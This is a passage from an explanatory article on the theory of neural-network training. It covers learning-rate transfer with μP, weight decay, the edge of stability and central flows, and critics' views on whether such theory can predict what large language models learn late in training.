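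| Simple measured laws | Scaling laws for loss | Nobody can reliably predict the exponents in advance |
| Theories of training settings | Rules for changing the learning rate with network size | The theory does not fully explain why the rules work so well |
| Patterns shared by different models | Vision and language models come to represent their inputs more similarly as they improve | The result depends on how researchers measure similarity |

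The linear networks suggest one way in which a skill could appear late and suddenly. Take a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn, and suppose the correct product of the weights is *s*. If the weights start small and equal, gradient descent with tiny steps changes their product *a* at the rate

d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

The product grows slowly while it is small, then quickly, and levels off at *s*. A larger linear network can learn many patterns this way at once, each with its own strength *s*. If every *a* starts at 0.001, the network has half learned a pattern of strength 2 by time 1.9, and one of strength 0.5 by time 6.2. At time 3, it has learned 99% of the strong pattern and 4% of the weak one. It then learns the rest of the weak pattern without any change in the data or the learning rate.

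### One layer, sixteen times wider

The best-known practical success concerns a network's width, the number of values each layer passes on. In one test by Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, the best learning rate for a simple network fell about tenfold as its width grew from 256 to 8,192. They worked out a rule, called maximal update parametrisation (μP), for changing the starting weights and learning rates with width so that the best settings for a small model also suit a large one.

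The reasoning is easiest to follow for one output *h* of a layer inside the network. The layer has *n* inputs, each of typical size 1:

*h* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel. If a typical weight has size *q*, the sum is typically about *q*√*n* in size. To keep the size of *h* near 1 at any width, the weights should start with a size of about 1/√*n*, as they already do in most networks.

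The changes made by training do not cancel. AdamW divides each gradient by its recent size, so a step moves every weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the step is meant to raise *h*, it raises the weights on positive inputs and lowers the weights on negative ones. Every term in the sum then goes up, and

change in *h* ≈ η · *n*

For a training step to change a layer's outputs by the same amount at every width, the learning rate must be inversely proportional to the layer's width. If 0.01 works best at width 256, a team should use 0.000625 at width 4,096. At 0.01, each step would change the wider layer's outputs 16 times as much as the narrower layer's.

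If the learning rate were much lower for the whole network, a wide model would hardly learn its embeddings. The embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers, looks up one row of weights rather than adding up *n* terms, so its steps have the same effect at any width. μP therefore has separate rules for different kinds of layer. It also starts the output layer with smaller weights than usual.

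Yang and colleagues searched for good settings on a model with about 40 million weights and a width of 256, then copied them to a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights and a width of 4,096. The search took 7% of the compute needed to pre-train the large model. The large model reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a re-run with OpenAI's original settings. That comparison is flawed because the re-run mistakenly used a different method of handling token positions and also used less precise numbers. A test on BERT-large, an older language model, is more convincing. Training diverged when the small model's settings were copied without μP, but copying them with μP gave a loss of 1.683, compared with 1.731 for the published settings.

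Tuning the learning rate on a small model and reusing it on a large one is still trial and error, but on a much smaller model. Yang and colleagues said they could not explain why the method is so useful. The small model has to be wide enough for its best learning rate to match the large model's, yet its loss must still be clearly worse, or there would be no reason to train the large model. Later work suggests that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings. *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) credits Soufiane Hayou with the first formal proof that the learning rate transfers across widths, but the proof covers only linear networks.

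### Where the transfer fails

Weight decay can spoil the transfer. AdamW scales the decay by the learning rate, so a rate 16 times lower makes the decay 16 times weaker. With a weight decay of 0.1, the starting weights in the example above fade over about 1,000 steps at width 256 but 16,000 steps at width 4,096. The two models may behave alike at first and then diverge.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that, in Llama-style models with up to a billion weights, the best learning rate carried over well to larger models only when the strength of the weight decay did not depend on the learning rate. With the usual form of decay, it carried over poorly on longer runs. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise cites research in which μP helped mainly early in training unless developers adjusted the weight decay. The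 best learning rate for a small model trained briefly may therefore be a poor choice for the late part of a long run.

The rule may also work for a different reason from the one in its derivation. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) notes that μP transfers learning rates well even though its assumptions do not hold in practice. It compares 16 ablations and identifies the embedding layer's much higher learning rate as the key factor. If that is right, the derivation explains only part of the rule's success.

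Other designs need their own rules. In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026), the best learning rate for a Transformer called nGPT did not transfer until the researchers changed how its settings scaled. The paper adds that researchers disagree about whether settings transfer between networks of different depths. *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), on networks for particle physics, reports clear instability when transferring a learning rate to large networks. But the developers of the video model in *Summer-22B* (2026) went from 30 million to a billion weights, and from 1,000 to 100,000 steps, with minimal adjustment.

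Simon said in an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds his research, that the method was used a lot "around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era" and has since become part of how people think about scaling. He advocates for theory and gave no evidence from inside a lab.

### Training at the edge of stability

A second result sets a limit on curvature, the steepness of the valley's sides in the river-valley account of learning-rate decay. Without noise, each step in a one-dimensional valley multiplies the distance from the river by 1 − η*h*, where *h* is now the curvature. If *h* is greater than 2/η, each step takes the model across the valley to a point farther from the river. At a learning rate of 0.4, the limit is 5. With a curvature of 5.5, the distance would double about every four steps, and training should break down.

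In practice, the curvature of a neural network tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η, then stays near that value. Researchers call this the edge of stability. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain why training survives there. When the model jumps back and forth across the valley, its average gradient is approximately

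∇*L* + ½σ²∇*S*

*L* is the loss, *S* is the largest curvature in any direction, and σ² is the average squared size of the jumps. The second term pushes the model towards places with lower curvature, and it gets stronger as the jumps grow. Once the curvature falls below the limit, the jumps shrink. In one small image network with a learning rate of 0.01, the curvature reached its limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. After that, the loss often rose for a few steps but kept falling in the long run.

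Each jump is very hard to predict, so researchers predict the smoothed path instead, called the central flow. Only one value of σ², the variance of the jumps, keeps the curvature exactly at the limit, so σ² can be calculated instead of fitted. On six kinds of network, the central flow closely matched the smoothed loss curve, the size of the jumps and the path of the weights.

All these networks were small and learned to classify images from a small dataset or to sort sequences. Every step used the whole training set, whereas language models train on batches, usually with momentum. The theory doesn't cover batches or momentum. It is also less accurate at high learning rates and often less accurate with cross-entropy, the loss used for language models. Cohen and colleagues expect the theory to hold for larger networks, because others have seen the edge of stability in them, but calculating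 the flow at that scale would take too much compute.

The theory may still help to explain learning-rate decay. A lower rate raises the limit of 2/η, so the curvature can grow. That would fit the rise in curvature that the MiniCPM team measured during the decay. The match is only suggestive, because that team trained on batches and measured curvature in a different direction.

### What the critics doubt

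Learning mechanics might predict a model's average loss and the best way to train it, but averages are a poor guide to particular skills. The theory might not show whether the model can write a working program, or how it does so. Simon and colleagues largely accept this. They compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability (the study of the internal workings of trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's abilities and personality to psychology, and they think all three are needed. That is sensible, but the paper's title sounds more ambitious than its programme, because even a complete learning mechanics would leave out much of what users and developers want explained.

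The theory also has few practical successes so far. Most of it explains patterns that experiments had already revealed. μP is the main exception, but engineers could have found much the same rule by measuring the best learning rate at several widths. Josh Albrecht, Imbue's technology chief, told Simon that practitioners have tended to see theory as "kind of useless or pointless". Simon replied that large laboratories have whole teams studying how each setting should change with the others, which he counts as an early form of theory. By that definition theory is thriving, but much of this work is still trial and error, with curves fitted to the results.

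Theorists also lack a theory of natural data and often assume very simple data instead. Simon and colleagues list such a theory among ten problems that they expect researchers to solve within a decade. The link between theory and frontier models is weak, which some critics take as evidence that the real complexity lies in the data. But the link would be just as weak if no compact explanation existed, and different networks can learn different things from the same text. Simon and colleagues reply to these critics that the field needs a theory of data as well as a theory of learning. The lack of a theory of data matters most for mid-training.

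Their programme includes reinforcement learning only as something that future solvable models might cover. It is harder to analyse than pre-training partly because the model generates its own training examples, so the data changes whenever the weights do. The more useful ideas about it, such as how clipping affects training with random rewards, have come from experiments on particular algorithms.

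The paper also addresses the objection that decades of work should have produced a theory by now. It argues that successful deep learning is recent, that researchers have far more to measure than before, and that other sciences took decades too. Another objection is that the networks theorists study are too simple. The paper argues that a theory of one component can be useful without a theory of the whole model, and one of its examples is theoretically motivated optimisers such as Muon. Careful tests disagree about how much faster Muon is than AdamW, which weakens the example.

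Others expect AI to work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think experts working with AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs, though they offer little evidence for this forecast. They also argue that people who want to oversee AI systems will need a theory they can understand, even if AI discovers it.

### Which theories would help late in training

To prevent late surprises, a theory has to predict the outcome of a training stage from something developers can measure beforehand. Curvature is one candidate. If later training shifts the weights by a distance *d* in the direction of greatest curvature, *S*, the loss on the original task rises by about ½*Sd*². When the curvature is at its limit of 2/η, where η is the learning rate, the rise is about *d*²/η. For the same shift, the loss of a run that ends at a tenth of its peak learning rate would then rise a tenth as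 much as that of a run that ends at a hundredth.

This might be why a gentler learning-rate decay gave Microsoft AI better results after reinforcement learning. It is only a conjecture, since the much lower rate in mid-training would have given the curvature time to catch up. But a team could test it on small models by measuring the curvature before post-training and the damage afterwards.

A theory of data could help with skills that emerge late. In the linear network, raising the strength of the weak pattern from 0.5 to 1 cuts the time it takes to be half learned from 6.2 to 3.5. If developers could measure the strength of a skill's signal in their training text, they might predict when the skill will appear and how much extra data would bring it forward. Nobody knows how to measure that strength for a skill such as long division.

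A more accurate law for average loss would help much less. Marin's loss forecasts were already close, but benchmark scores remained hard to predict from them. Better rules for the learning rate would save compute but would not show what a model will learn from a reward. Even a very good theory of averages would probably not have predicted that a reward for a nerdy style would favour mentions of goblins.
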